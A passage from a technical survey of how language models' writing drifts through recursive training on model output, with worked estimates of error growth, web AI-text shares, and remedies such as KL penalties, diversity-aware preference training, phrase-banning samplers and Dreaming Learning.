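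Sharpening doesn't weaken with more text, so it is the greater concern for a developer who trains on large amounts of model output. Filtering can have a similar effect. In one version of their story experiment, Guo and colleagues discarded the 20% of stories that scored lowest on a test of grammatical acceptability. Diversity then fell much faster, probably because the filter favoured ordinary sentences over inventive ones. Developers routinely filter their training text for quality, which could reduce diversity in the same way.

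It is harder to predict how much fitting error would affect larger models. It affected SmolLM2 much less than it did GPT-2, but the two models differ in many ways. Apart from Gemma-2-27B, the models in these loops had at most about 4 billion parameters.

Most of these experiments used the output of one model and replaced all the training text in each round, which a developer who has human writing has no reason to do. Real training text also comes from many models and people, and people choose which model answers to publish and often edit them first.

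## Does recursive training matter when human text stays in the mix?

Developers usually keep their human text when they collect new text, so model output is added to it instead of replacing it. This keeps errors from growing without limit, as they can when each model trains only on the previous model's output, but rare or distinctive language can still become rarer. Researchers disagree about how much harm remains, partly because they mean different things by "model collapse".

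### Adding text instead of replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained sequences of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. In one version of the experiment, the next model trained only on this new text. In the other, it trained on the original stories plus everything the earlier models had written.

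The loss on held-out original stories rose from round to round when new model-written text replaced the old text, but stayed level or fell when the new text was added to the old. The extra text doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely model-written text still got worse, though more slowly.

The researchers explain the result with linear regression, but estimating an average shows the same effect. Suppose the first model estimates an average from human measurements and is off by a random error $e_1$. It then generates an equal number of new measurements centred on its estimate. A second model trained only on these has the error $e_1$ plus its own error, $e_2$. Each round adds another error, so the expected squared error of the $n$th model is $n$ times that of the first.

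If the old data stays, the new batch in round $n$ makes up only $1/n$ of the total, so its error moves the estimate by only $e_n/n$. The total error is then

$$e_1 + \frac{e_2}{2} + \frac{e_3}{3} + \dots + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

If $V$ is the expected squared error of the first estimate, the expected squared error after $n$ rounds is

$$V\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,V \approx 1.64\,V$$

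After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original if each round's data replaces the earlier data, and 1.55 times if it is added to the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the same factors apply to linear regression. When data accumulates, the error stays bounded even though the human share of the data shrinks towards zero.

The proof assumes that each round's errors are random, so it doesn't cover a consistent bias towards common wording. In the earlier example of sharpening, a 70–30 choice sampled at a temperature of 0.9 became 92–8 after ten rounds of replacement. With accumulation it would reach only about 74–26, but the more common option's share would keep rising, more and more slowly, and eventually approach 100%. In the TinyStories experiment, loss didn't rise even at a temperature of 0.3. However, accumulation also gave each model more training than the last,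 which could have hidden some damage.

Accumulation also didn't preserve every detail in a parallel experiment with pictures of faces. Later models still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a bleaker conclusion about mixed data. They analysed a single round of linear regression in which a share $p$ of the data is synthetic and follows a slightly wrong rule. With $n$ data points and $d$ unknowns, the error is approximately

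$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $c^2$ is the average squared gap between the right rule and the wrong one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The table uses $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 100$ and $c^2 = 1$, which represents very poor synthetic data.

| Data points | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
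| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With 1% synthetic data, increasing the training set from 1 million to 100 million points only halves the error, when it should fall a hundredfold. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse, although the model stops improving rather than getting worse, and at a 1% share its error levels off at a very low value. Giving the synthetic data less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

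The same researchers trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and model-written children's stories. Even moderate amounts of model-written text made the models improve more slowly as the amount of training data grew. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't show that.

Both this experiment and the TinyStories one used model-written stories as their real data rather than human writing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, and Mixtral wrote the stories that Dohmatob and colleagues used. The experiments show what happens when a small model's text is mixed with the already simple and uniform text of a larger model.

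The two proofs conflict less than their titles suggest. In the averaging example, ten batches of human data would reduce the error to a tenth of its original size, while one human batch and nine from models would increase it to 1.55 times that size. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar result, in which accumulation produced a worse final model than training only on real data. Accumulation stops errors from growing without limit, but adding model output doesn't reduce them the way adding fresh human data does.

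The more practical disagreement is over what synthetic data should be compared with. It is worse than an equal amount of human data, but a developer who has run out of human text can only add synthetic text or add nothing. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, with the same noise and number of unknowns, 10,000 human data points give an error of 0.010. Adding 10,000 synthetic points lowers the error to 0.0075 if $c^2$ is 0.01 but raises it to 0.030 if $c^2$ is 0.1.

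In language models, the kind of synthetic text also seems to matter. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that rephrased text, mixed with natural text in the right proportion, helped substantially in a single round of training. Textbook-style text often made models worse, even when most of the mixture was natural. The range of word sequences could also shrink while the model benefited overall, so a lower loss doesn't prove that a model has kept its variety.

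### What counts as collapse?

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some are based on error on real data, and count any increase, only a catastrophic increase, or only growth without limit as collapse. Others are based on what the model loses, such as rare content or all of its variety.

Two groups therefore drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The group that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. The plateau in *Strong Model Collapse* likewise counts as collapse if the term means that more data stops helping, but not if it means that error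 grows without limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic loss of quality is unlikely because developers don't discard existing internet text after training each model. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this isn't an independent assessment of it. They add that even in a closed loop of simple resampling, the time until only one output remains is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy. With about a quadrillion tokens of text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the effect.

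That calculation is a poor guide to rare words, which disappear much sooner. In the closed loop described earlier, a word with five expected copies had a 42% chance of disappearing within ten rounds, regardless of the collection's size.

With accumulation, a word in the original text can't vanish from the training data, but it can become rarer. Suppose it appears once, and each model reproduces word frequencies exactly apart from sampling. The chance that none of the next nine batches contains it is

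$$e^{-(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/9)} = 0.06$$

In those cases, its share falls to a tenth of the original.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare content, but they can't say how much or how fast. They warn that marginalised groups may suffer most. They also know of no work that connects such losses to whether data accumulates. Of the definitions of collapse, the loss of rare content matters most for dialects and unusual registers, but it has the weakest theory.

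### What people choose to publish

The accumulation experiments put everything a model writes into the next training set. In practice, people discard some drafts and edit others, and websites rank what remains. This selection can strengthen or weaken a model's habits.

Suppose a model uses "tapestry" in 20% of its drafts, and people publish a quarter of the drafts with the word and half of those without it. The share of published drafts that contain the word is $0.05/(0.05 + 0.40)$, or 11%. If people instead published half of the drafts with the word and a quarter of those without it, the share would be 33%.

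Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studied this process mathematically with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. In the simplest version, each round replaces a share $\alpha$ of the public text with $M$ newly generated words. As in a closed loop, a word's frequency $\mu$ stays the same on average, but chance changes it with variance

$$\frac{\alpha^2\mu(1-\mu)}{M}$$

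For a batch of the same size, replacing 10% of the text instead of all of it makes the variance 100 times smaller.

Riis then added selection by letting the models look several words ahead before choosing what to publish. If they publish only text that is typical of the existing collection, the collection settles into a state that a model with a short memory could reproduce by itself. Longer-range patterns disappear, and looking ahead no longer helps. If the models instead select for a quality that short-memory models can't produce, some longer-range structure survives indefinitely.

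Riis showed part of this by repeatedly training three-word models on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Without a filter, rare word combinations disappeared and the text became more generic. Riis also tried a filter that favoured phrases the model could continue for several more words without falling back on a shorter context. The model kept more of its three-word contexts, but the text became more repetitive. Filtering for smooth text can therefore reduce variety, as the grammar filter did in the story experiment described earlier.

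Selection also leaves out the failed attempts, by people and models, that led to a published proof or working program. The finished work is a good example to copy, but the failed attempts could teach a later model how to search. Riis doesn't claim that large language models behave exactly like n-gram models, so the theory shows which kinds of selection could preserve variety but not how strong the effects are on the real web.

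### How much of the web do models write?

The broadest estimate of how much web content is AI-generated comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It samples 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, samples English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studies newly published English pages saved by the Internet Archive. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports the marketing agency Graphite's analysis of new English articles.

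| Source | Pages | Date | Share written or edited by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published, English | Mid-2025 | 35% |
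| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles and listicles | Early 2025 to March 2026 | About 50% |

All of these figures depend on software that detects model-written text, and Visokay and colleagues did the most to correct for its mistakes. The basic correction is the one Holzwarth and colleagues used for marker words, applied to the detector's flags instead.

Visokay and colleagues' main detector caught 72.5% of fully model-written English text in labelled examples. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no model-written text. At these rates, if the detector flagged 27% of pages, the estimated true share would be $(0.27 - 0.045)/(0.725 - 0.045)$, or 33%. The researchers' version of this correction also combined two detectors and let the error rates vary by type of page.

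The estimated range for the overall share, 22.9 to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. The detector caught only 36% of the model-written text in the non-English examples, and those examples came from 2023-era models. The two detectors also tended to miss the same English pages, which would make the estimate too low.

The gap between the two estimates for English pages is a larger concern. If Bestvater and colleagues' detector missed the same share of pages as Visokay and colleagues' did, and wrongly flagged 1%, correcting for these errors would raise their estimate from 10% to only about 13%. The studies set different thresholds for flagging a page, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text. Nobody has shown how much of the gap these choices explain.

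The figures for dated pages may not represent the whole web either. Pew Research Center reports in its methodology that only 10 to 15% of pages carried a publication date, and these were not a random subset.

The model-written share may grow differently among new pages than among all pages. Graphite estimates that its share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues estimate that over roughly the same period, its share of all pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 over the previous two years. Both can be right, because the overall share keeps rising as long as new pages contain more model-written text than old ones. But a flat share of new articles can't by itself explain why the overall share began rising faster. That could come from more new pages or from pages that aren't articles.

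These shares also don't measure how much model-written text enters a training set. A lightly edited page can count the same as one written entirely by a model, and developers don't use every page. The amount depends on which sites they choose. Visokay and colleagues estimate a share of 27.5% on the least-linked sites, 11.6% on the most-linked ones and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

Dolezal and colleagues found that web pages written by or with the help of models were on average 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were. They found no significant link between the amount of model text in a month and the similarity of writing style, but the test was weak. They had only 33 months of data, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.34 to be significant, and they measured style by counting shared three-character sequences.

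### Do people pick up models' language?

If people start writing and speaking more like models, the models' drift can seem to shrink even if the models haven't changed. For example, if a model uses a word four times as often as people do, and people then double their use of it, the ratio falls to two.

Word counts from the web can't directly show whether recursive training matters, because they mix human and model text. Bestvater and colleagues counted typical features of model writing on pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. From early 2023 to 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and a set of words including "delve" and "tapestry" rose from 11.9 to 26.0. The early 2023 figures probably come from few pages, since ChatGPT was only months old. Since early 2024, em dashes have doubled, but the words have hardly become more common.

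Speech is better evidence, because people usually choose their own words in conversation. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied 740,249 hours of content and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", were appearing more in everyday conversation. But some speakers may have been reading model-written scripts, and some of the words may already have been spreading, as almost all the overused words in Juzek and Ward's study were.

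The variety of online writing also fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, as described earlier. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw a University of Southern California study of this drop, told Axios that even people who don't use chatbots are beginning to write more like them. The drop could also come from people publishing model-written text, so it doesn't prove that people are imitating chatbots.

Some people are instead making their writing less like a model's. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches about AI at the Poynter Institute, told Axios that he now avoids em dashes so that readers won't think a model wrote his work.

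Vanmassenhove notes that the printing press helped standardise spelling and grammar and favoured dominant dialects. She argues that language models are different because they write the text themselves, and she expects them to reduce the variety within languages. She bases this forecast on translation experiments and closed loops rather than on measurements of how people now write.

### Forecasts of collapse

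Estimates of the growth of model-written text on the web are uncertain, but they are based on measurements. Predictions of when this text will damage future models depend on much weaker evidence. In *Future of AI Models*, Satharasi and Iyengar (2025) tried to estimate a date from the similarity of English Wikipedia articles between 2013 and 2025. Similarity was already rising before the public had access to large language models. They attribute this to earlier neural networks used for translation and text clean-up, but human editors following shared templates and style rules could also have made articles more alike.

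To forecast how real models will change, researchers would need to know how much model-written text gets through each developer's filters and how it differs from the human text it is mixed with. They would also need to measure rare words and registers separately, because these can disappear while the average loss keeps improving. None of the studies above traced a change in a commercial model's language to model-written pages in its training data.

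## What keeps a model's language from drifting, and at what cost?

Developers can counter drift when they choose the training text, define the reward, and pick which answers to compare, and also when the finished model writes. Remedies that act on the output can work even if nobody knows what caused the drift, but they usually require extra computation every time the model writes.

### Choosing the training text

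The simplest way to keep a model from losing a register is replay, which means mixing the old kind of text into the new training data. Replay worked well in the translation game. A model tends to use a register as often as it appears in the training data, so keeping one at 5% of the output takes only one old example for every 19 new ones.

The developer has to know what to protect, though. For example, a random sample of web text would contain almost none of the formality instructions that the translation models described earlier needed. A developer without the original data can replay answers the model wrote before tuning, but this preserves the model's existing habits along with its abilities.

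Filtering out model-written text is less reliable. Suppose models had written 33% of a collection. If a detector had the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for English, deleting every page it flagged would reduce that share to about 12%. The detector catches less model-written text in other languages, so there the share would fall only to about 25%. Filters also delete human writing, and they can remove more of some dialects than others, as C4's block list did with African American English.

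Known tics are easier to find, but only if the developer searches the right data. Citing Hamilton and Mimno, *Narrative Flattening* (2026) attributes the recurring names and settings in models' stories to preference data, so cleaning the pretraining text would not remove them.

Developers can also verify model-written examples before training on them. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, a model answers each problem many times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. The correct answers keep the relative proportions they had in the model's output, so the method doesn't itself favor one correct wording over another. If 2% of answers are correct, each usable example takes 50 attempts on average. The program checks only the result, so drifted wording can still get through.

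### How strong should the KL penalty be?

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of being right by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the model starts with accuracy $A$ and the developer wants accuracy $\mu$, the penalty strength should be

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} - \ln\frac{A}{1-A}}$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests thinking in terms of target accuracy, because $\beta$ has no obvious meaning by itself. The table applies the formula to a model that starts at 40% accuracy and gives the smallest possible KL divergence, in both directions, at each accuracy.

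| Accuracy | $\beta$ | Drift from policy to initial model | Drift from initial model to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.23 | 0.08 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| 99.99% | 0.10 | 0.92 | 4.85 |
| 100% | towards 0 | 0.92 | infinite |

These columns give two curves of reward against drift. Measured in the direction that KL penalties use, drift is only 0.92 nats at perfect accuracy. Measured in the other direction, which Sullivan and Koller use for drift from human language, the last fraction of a percent of accuracy adds more drift than all the earlier gains combined. They sketch a curve of this kind, with reward approaching its maximum as drift grows without limit, but they have not measured how steep it is for any real task.

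In real training, models drift further than the table suggests because they also pick up habits that don't increase the reward. Suppose a solution contains ten places where the initial model used each of two equally good wordings half the time, and the policy now always uses the same one. This adds $10 \ln 2 = 6.9$ nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.69, a large part of the reward for a correct answer. At DeepSeek's setting of 0.001 it is 0.007, which hardly matters. A strong penalty also restricts useful changes because, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, it limits how much a policy changes but not the direction.

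Some RLVR recipes drop the penalty. According to Dymetman, their developers argue that it is unnecessarily conservative for long chains of thought. The arithmetic above gives one reason, since a long solution has many more places to differ from the initial model. The penalty also adds computation, because the initial model has to compute probabilities for every answer.

In theory, even a tiny penalty should preserve variety. As the penalty's weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which gives only correct answers and keeps them in their original proportions. But a real network usually can't match that distribution exactly, and the penalty then determines which imperfect approximation training favors.

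Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. Their KL divergences from the initial model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. The repetitive policy's reward is 0.05 higher and its KL penalty is $0.78\beta$ larger, so it scores better on the training objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064. The example is artificial, but it shows how lowering $\beta$ to gain accuracy can make a model give the same answer more often.

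### Matching a target distribution

Developers can instead write down the distribution of answers they want and train the model to match it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) compared this approach with ordinary reward training in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They proved that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already matches a target distribution, the optimum described earlier. However, the developer controls that target only indirectly, through the reward and $\beta$. An explicit target can also cover properties of a whole collection of texts. For example, a developer could require half of all texts to mention women, which no score for a single text can express.

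In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to RLVR, with the filtered model as the target. They used a family of divergences set by $\alpha$, which ranges from 0 to 1. When $\alpha$ is near 1, training behaves like standard reinforcement learning, which penalizes wrong answers heavily but the loss of correct ones only lightly. Lowering $\alpha$ toward 0 increases the penalty for losing any correct answer and allows more mistakes. Rejection sampling fine-tuning is a special case at this lower end.

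They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check, and tested it on 200 other theorems. They measured how often one attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 256 attempts did.

The model trained with GRPO and no KL penalty did much better than the original model on a single attempt, but the original overtook it by 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model produced the same proof 16 times. A penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ improved single attempts by less but largely preserved the range of theorems the model could prove. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 gave the best results over 256 attempts, while values close to 1 matched reinforcement learning on single attempts and usually kept more variety.

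No setting was best on both measures, so a developer has to choose a trade-off between them. A user who wants one reliable proof should choose differently from a mathematician who can check hundreds. The method has so far worked on one model and one task, and results on formal proofs are weak evidence about English prose. The researchers also had to cap the training signal because training was otherwise unstable at low values of $\alpha$.

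### Choosing preference pairs for variety

Ordinary preference training contrasts the best answer with the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only how the pairs are chosen:

1. Sample many answers to a prompt (100 in their story experiment) and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the answers near the top of the score range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A setting $\rho$ determines how much of the range each group covers.
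3. Take the most unusual answer from the top group and the most ordinary one from the bottom group. Train on this pair with DPO.

An answer counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability or if it contains words that are rare among the other answers. At $\rho = 0$ the method is ordinary DPO.

When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. After DPO on freshly sampled answers, the model produced only 12 different first names per 100 valid descriptions. With the new method it produced 52, and the quality scores were slightly higher than with DPO.

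In another test, the models listed five keywords for a story title. At $\rho = 30\%$, the method produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. The untuned Llama then wrote a one-paragraph story from each list, and the table shows the results for 16 stories per title.

| Model that chose the keywords | Different words | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 766 | 0.161 |
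| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| New method, $\rho = 10\%$ | 737 | 0.163 |
| New method, $\rho = 30\%$ | 814 | 0.160 |
| New method, $\rho = 50\%$ | 921 | 0.153 |

The gain over DPO at $\rho = 30\%$ shrank to 15% in the full stories, probably because the same untuned model wrote all of them. A reward model scored the quality, and reward models have their own biases, so a comparison by readers would be more convincing.

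Pushing for variety can also select bad answers. *DIVE* (2025) reports that choosing training examples for diversity alone made a model less accurate, so its method discards extreme outliers first. Later methods build diversity into the reward. One of them, DARLING, groups answers by meaning (*Creative Priming*, 2026). *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) gives a model more pretraining on creative writing, then rewards groups of stories for differing from one another.

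*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found that DARLING generally kept or increased useful variety compared with GRPO in Llama 3.1 8B. But all the training methods it tested also made answers more varied on tasks with a well-specified objective, where users want consistency. These methods compare a model's answers with one another, not with human writing, so they can make its writing more varied without making it more like human writing.

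### Suppressing overused phrases

A developer who knows which phrases a model overuses can block them without finding the cause. Banning single tokens is too crude, because if a tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word bans everything that starts with "cat". Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built a sampler that waits until a banned phrase appears, returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The new probability is

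$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the ban. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "mural" 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, "tapestry" falls to 0.0099. The sampler ignores words less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, which rules out "mural", so "tapestry" stays. With $s = 0.4$ it would fall to about 0.0001 and "mural" would win.

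At full strength, the sampler removed every banned phrase from stories by Gemma 3 12B, and a language model judged the writing slightly better than before. The sampler also handles patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". But going back and rewriting slows generation. A list of 1,000 banned patterns cut generation speed by 69%, and a list of 8,000 cut it by 96%, making the wait about 25 times as long, though few users need lists of this length.

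To avoid this delay, the researchers trained the model itself to suppress the banned phrases. Each training example stops just before a banned phrase, as in a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and stops before "Elara". Training lowers the score of "Elara" and raises the scores of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", until the alternatives lead by a set margin. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens.

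With 4,000 banned patterns, this method removed 90% of them from Gemma's stories. The writing score went from 67.8 to 67.3 out of 100, and vocabulary diversity fell by 2%. DPO on the same examples removed 81%, lowered the writing score to 58.2 and cut diversity by 18%.

The safeguards account for much of the difference. In a separate test, the researchers changed them one at a time.

| Training | Banned patterns removed | Writing score |
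|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 |
| Default settings | 85% | 67.9 |
| No limit on changes to the chosen and rejected tokens | 95% | 39.7 |
| Training continues past the margin | 98% | 19.6 |
| Stronger limit on changes to those tokens | 56% | 69.7 |

Removing the last few phrases did far more harm than removing most of them. The method also worked on a Mistral model, but on Llama 3.3 70B the researchers had to restrict training to the output layer, and it removed only 66% of the phrases. Language models assigned all the writing scores. Paech and colleagues warn that automatic ban lists could suppress dialects and minority styles, so they recommend that a person check each list.

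### Does suppressing one habit bring up another?

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested this with names. The researchers had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and measured the chance that two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories shared a name. They separated familiar names from all others, counting a name as familiar if it made up at least 2% of a model's characters before any intervention. They also checked what share of the names appeared in official name registers.

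| Strategy | Chance of sharing a familiar name | Chance of sharing another name | Real names in English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban the 20 commonest names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| A reviewer requests new names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Reject names that become common | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

When the prompt banned the names it used most, Gemma began to use "Hemlock", which appeared 44 times. Total repetition still fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, and the increase in new repetition was only about a sixth of the decrease in the old. The researchers conclude that ban lists only move repetition elsewhere, but their figures show that only some of it moved. The more obvious harm was that models replaced real names with invented ones.

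Training can have the same side effect. In a version of Gemma tuned with Paech and colleagues' method, the banned names became rare while other names became more common. The tuned model also used its most common English sentence openings about half as often, but its use of its most common Spanish opening did not change.

The most effective strategy keeps a running count of how often each name is used. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. A program rejects any set containing a name that has already been given to at least 2% of the characters, either in the model's earlier stories or in the current run. Asking for several sets removed 89% of the repetition by itself, and adding the count raised this to 95%. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as writing the story directly.

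It is unclear whether readers care. Three people, one of them an author of the paper, compared pairs of stories without knowing which strategy had produced each. They found the names from the counting method more natural in 6 of the 8 comparisons with a clear winner, but judged the original stories more creative in 7 of 10. Either result could easily be due to chance. Changing the names left the plots much the same.

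### Style instructions and second drafts

In the same study, a general instruction to avoid clichéd names produced no significant improvement, and repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models. In one case, the instruction raised the share of stories with the same opening from 32.5% to 53.8%. The researchers suggest that mentioning what to avoid may make it more likely. Listing specific names to avoid worked much better, so a prompt that bans particular phrases is worth trying before methods that need more resources, as long as someone checks for new phrases that replace the banned ones.

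A second model can also review or rewrite the text. In the name study, a reviewer model checked each story against a database and could return it for revision up to three times. This took 2.65 model calls on average and between 470 and 16,885 tokens per story. Readers preferred the reviewed stories to the originals in 8 of 9 clear comparisons. This was the study's only significant preference, but one such result in nine tests could well appear by chance.

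A rewriter can add its own habits to every text it edits. It can also change the meaning, so someone has to compare the rewrite with the original when accuracy matters.

### Dreaming Learning

Retraining on low-temperature text makes common choices more common in each round. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, try to counter this during training. The model also generates text at a raised temperature $T_d$, which makes its choices more even, and learns from that text alongside the usual data:

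$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dream}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much the "dreamed" text counts. Suppose sampling at a temperature of 0.8 has turned an 85–15 choice into 90–10 in the training text. If $T_d = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a model that fits both losses perfectly chooses the common option about 85.5% of the time, close to the original 85%. But if people really choose that option 90% of the time, the same settings still lower the model's rate to about 85.5%, because the method reduces skew regardless of its source.

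The researchers first tested the method on a small network learning a random process with ten states. In each of 5,000 rounds, they sampled 5,000 symbols from the network at a temperature of 0.7 and added them to its training data. Without dreaming, the network moved steadily towards repeating fixed cycles, even though the original data stayed in the training set. With dreaming, it remained stable but forgot its current state somewhat faster than the real process does.

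In a small recurrent language model trained on three novels, loss on human text rose about 90 times faster per round at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1. With dreaming, the loss did not rise at either temperature. This supports the earlier concern that adding text instead of replacing it doesn't stop sharpening.

The result for GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is much weaker. After 15 rounds at a temperature of 0.8, perplexity on human text reached about 1,960 without dreaming and 980 with it, which is still badly damaged. Dreaming also roughly doubled the compute needed for generation per step, and the best settings differed between experiments. A full search for GPT-2 would have taken 88 runs, so the researchers tried only a few combinations. Sampling at a temperature of 1 and keeping plenty of human text are simpler precautions to try first.

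### Matching remedies to causes

In the table, "small models only" means that the evidence comes from models with at most about 8 billion parameters.

| Cause of drift | Remedy | Main price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning text leaves out a register | Replay examples of that register | The developer must know what to protect | Translation tasks |
| Fine-tuning text has unnatural phrasing | Train on the model's own answers | Sampling and a judge | One Norwegian model with 11 billion parameters |
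| A reward model overvalues a style | Add counterfactual pairs to its training data | Can overcorrect | Tests of reward models, with no policy trained |
| Preference training narrows the answers | Choose pairs for variety as well as quality | Lower quality scores at high settings | **Small models only** |
| A rewarded tic spreads to other answers | Remove the reward and filter saved answers | Finding the source | One commercial case, with no figures after both fixes |
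| RLVR narrows the range of solutions | Use a stronger KL penalty or match a target distribution | Fewer correct first attempts | **Small models only** |
| RLVR mixes languages | Reward consistent language | Small loss on programming | **Small models only** for the measured cost |
| A model overuses known phrases | Block them while sampling, or train them out | Slower output, or retraining and possible substitutes | Models with 12 to 70 billion parameters |
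| A model repeats names across stories | Keep a running count and reject common names | 3.3 times the tokens | 20 models, including commercial ones |
| Recursive training accumulates errors | Keep the human text and add to it | Less improvement than from new human text | **Small models only** |
| Low-temperature text sharpens the next model | Dreaming Learning | About twice the generation cost, plus tuning | **Small models only** |
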